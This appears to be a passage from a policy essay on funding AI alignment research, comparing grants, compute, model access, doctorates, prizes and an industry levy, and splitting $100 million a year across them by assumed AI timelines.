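|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | No grants for the topic | $600,000 to $1 million per project | Over 800 applications in Britain | Relabelling |
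| Programme director | Plans that change too slowly | About $20 million a year | ARIA redirected its programme quickly | One person's wrong forecast |
| Public compute | Too few chips | About $2 an hour for a rented H100 | US pilot served about 900 teams and educators | Other research uses most of it |
| Guaranteed model access | Closed models | Several million dollars a year for checks and secure computers | EU law on platform data | Companies delay or narrow access |
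| Doctoral places | Too few trained people | About $500,000 per doctorate | Steady supply, but most AI graduates join industry | Graduates leave alignment |
| Chairs | Careers that punish risk | About $500,000 a year each | Over 100 AI chairs in Canada | The professor changes subject |
| Time-limited organisation | Small, scattered teams | $10 million or more a year | Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas | The wrong goal |
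| Prize | Unknown people with good ideas | Paid mostly on success | Self-driving cars | No fair way to judge the winner |
| Levy or minimum safety share | No stable source of money | Labs pay | Britain's gambling levy | Labs relabel spending, or the money sits unused |

Open calls for grant proposals suit subjects with many possible approaches, because the funder doesn't have to know in advance which is best. They also favour people who already know the grant system. NSF could reach some of these people cheaply by supplementing its AI grants. It made about 8,800 of them between 2017 and May 2023, according to Schoeberl and Dohmen, which is roughly 1,400 a year. Adding $50,000 to one in ten new grants for an alignment experiment would cost about $7 million a year. Many of the results would be minor, but some professors would find a subject they wanted to keep working on.

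Myers knows of no major grant meant only to help scientists change fields. Funders nearly always pay for results, so applicants have to look productive in a field they haven't learned yet. A switching grant could pay a cryptographer's salary for a year while they read, visited an alignment group and ran small experiments. The funder would judge a full proposal at the end of the year. Some recipients would use the grant just to take a paid break from teaching, so it makes sense to keep these grants small.

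A programme director works better than an open call when the funded projects have to fit together, as a proof checker and the tools that write proofs do. The director can also reject a project that meets the wording of a call but is only existing work relabelled as alignment. But few people understand the field well enough for the job, and philanthropists and labs offer them much more money.

**Compute.** The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, and its first call invited work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, far more than the pilot received. European governments have built more computing capacity. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million, and JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 chips. Scientists of all kinds compete for time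 on these machines, so alignment researchers would need a reserved share to benefit reliably.

Public compute also allows experiments that can't be done on closed models. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on a national supercomputer. They also published its training data and intermediate versions, so outsiders can trace where its faults began. The largest version is ten times the size of the largest models that university groups can train on a few chips.

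A smaller scheme would still make a large difference. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes eight H100s about 32 days, which costs roughly $12,300 at $2 per chip-hour. Comparing two training methods, with three runs each, would cost about $74,000. Few professors can cover this from an ordinary grant, but a national programme could easily afford it. The same chips can also train more capable models, so the programme would have to check how people use them.

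Governments can require AI labs to give researchers access to their models, as well as pay for that access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to share data with approved researchers. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and the applicant's independence from commercial interests. If the regulator approves the application, the platform must provide the data. A similar law for AI could let approved researchers run experiments on a lab's model inside a secure computer system and take away the results, but not the model's parameters.

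Europe's experience suggests that this would be slow. The law dates from 2022, but the detailed rules on access to internal data took effect only in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. AI labs would have a better excuse for resisting, since a stolen model could be dangerous. The public money would pay for secure computers and for technical staff who can judge whether a lab's security objection is real or a pretext.

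Public money can fund doctoral places, which build a field slowly, and research chairs, which give it a lasting base in universities. Canada's 2017 AI strategy, which began with C$125 million, has supported over 100 research chairs and helped keep leading AI scientists in the country. The best evidence for this kind of support comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy that funds scientists for years at a time and lets them change direction. *Off the beaten path* cites research showing that this led biomedical scientists to explore new lines of work. The institute picks exceptional people, so an ordinary scheme would probably have a smaller effect.

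Job security seems to matter as much as the length of the grant. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed American academics about hypothetical grants and found that longer grants made only those with permanent posts more willing to take risks. A five-year grant for long-term alignment theory would therefore do more to encourage a tenured professor than an assistant professor, who would also need a promise of job security from the university.

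**Public money could fund organisations with one goal.** FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* describes how the philanthropist Paul Allen put $100 million into a brain science institute in 2003 so that a tightly coordinated team could map gene expression in the mouse brain. The team finished in about three years. No single professor would have had a good career reason to do it, because the work was repetitive and the result was a shared tool.

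An alignment version could build a large public set of models with planted faults, on which anyone could test methods for finding hidden goals. Such a project has a clear end, after which the staff can leave. The format is a poor way to fund open-ended theory, because nobody can specify the finished product in advance. American policy has become more favorable to it. When the White House asked for advice on science funding in November 2025, IFP, a Washington think tank, devoted part of its reply to new institutions that would complement universities.

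**Prizes.** DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a car that could drive itself across a desert, and no entrant got further than about 12 kilometres. It doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished the next year. The winner of a race is easy to identify. Judging was harder for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, which offered prizes in 2022 for ways to make a model report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly for promising ideas rather than solutions. This was a cheap way to find new people. But prizes exclude anyone who can't afford to work unpaid, so they suit small puzzles and reports of specific flaws better than three-year projects.

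A government could also fund a $100 million programme through a small levy on the labs' spending on compute. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic would spend about $18 billion if it continued at the rate of the first half of the year. A levy of 0.15 per cent on their combined spending would raise about $100 million. No lab would move abroad to avoid a levy that small, although one of several per cent might tempt a lab to leave.

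Britain's gambling levy is a recent model for making an industry fund research without letting it choose the projects. Since April 2025, gambling companies have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of their income from gambling, before costs, depending on the type of business. The levy replaced voluntary donations and should raise about £100 million a year, a fifth of it for research run through the national research funder.

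A law could instead require each lab to spend a minimum share of its own research budget on safety, such as the one-third that Bengio and colleagues proposed. If the law applied to every lab, none would fall behind its rivals by complying. But each lab would still decide what to study and what to count as safety, so an auditor would need detailed rules and access to internal records. A levy is the better way to fund independent research.

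Raising money doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend it well. From 1983 to 2014, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their waste. The fund grew to over $40 billion, but the United States still has no permanent store. A finance ministry could also use an AI levy as a reason to cut its existing research funding. The law creating the levy should therefore specify who will award the grants and by when.

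### Dividing $100 million a year

The right division depends on how soon results have to arrive. Let *l* be the number of years before an instrument produces useful results, and *T* the number of years until advanced AI. The part of the remaining time in which the instrument helps is

useful share = 1 − *l* ÷ *T*,

or zero if *l* is longer than *T*. An ordinary grant programme that takes two years to produce its first papers has a useful share of zero if advanced AI is two years away, and 87 per cent if it is fifteen years away. Rented compute for groups that already have experiments planned might take half a year, which gives 75 and 97 per cent. Delay decides almost everything in the short case and very little in the long one.

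The division below assumes that the government adds this money to what philanthropists already spend. It also assumes that a project costs $600,000, a doctoral student $100,000 a year including tuition, a chair $500,000 a year, and each staff member at a research organisation $500,000 including computing. The levy has no row because it is a way of raising the $100 million. The delays are guesses based partly on the programmes that have run so far.

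| Instrument | Delay in years | AI in 2 years | AI in 15 years | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open calls | 1.5 to 2 | $10m | $20m | $15m |
| Programme directors | 1 | $20m | $10m | $15m |
| Rented compute | 0.5 | $25m | $15m | $20m |
| Access to models | 0.5 if labs cooperate | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Doctoral places and chairs | 5 for new doctorates, 2 for chairs | $0 | $30m | $15m |
| Time-limited organisations | 1 | $30m | $10m | $20m |
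| Prizes | 1 | $5m | $5m | $5m |

The last column averages the two before it, for someone who thinks two years and fifteen years are equally likely. The money in it would pay for 25 new projects a year, about three-quarters of a programme the size of ARIA's, and the rental of about 1,140 H100s around the clock. It would also support 100 doctoral students, ten chairs and one organisation of about 40 people.

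If advanced AI is two years away, the government has to work with people who are already trained. Its $10 million for open calls would go mainly to groups with projects under way, because new projects would finish too late. The $30 million for organisations would employ about 60 people. There are only about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide, so many of those 60 would come from other alignment groups, and the money would help more by improving coordination and equipment than by adding researchers. The $10 million for lab access is worth spending only if the labs agree quickly, since a new law would take too long. If they refuse, the money should go to compute for work on open-weight models.

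With fifteen years left, training becomes much more attractive. A student who starts now costs $500,000 and finishes with ten years left. If half of these students stay in alignment, the average student does five years of alignment research after qualifying, at a public cost of $100,000 a year, because later employers pay the salaries. The $30 million would support 20 chairs and 200 students at a time, with 40 starting each year. The students who start in the first ten years would add about 200 researchers, a third of the field's present size.

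The cost estimate depends heavily on the guess that half of graduates will stay in alignment. If only a tenth do, each year of research costs $500,000, and open calls are probably better value. A graduate who works on alignment at a lab counts as staying, since the public benefits from the work whoever pays for it.

A funder who expects advanced AI in fifteen years should spend on doctorates early, then taper that spending off and move the money towards compute and organisations as the date approaches. A student who starts eight years from now would have only two years left to do research after finishing, so the expected cost of each year of research rises from $100,000 to $500,000. A government that is unsure of the date could adjust its spending in the same way whenever its forecast changes, but it would have to keep paying for students who have already started.
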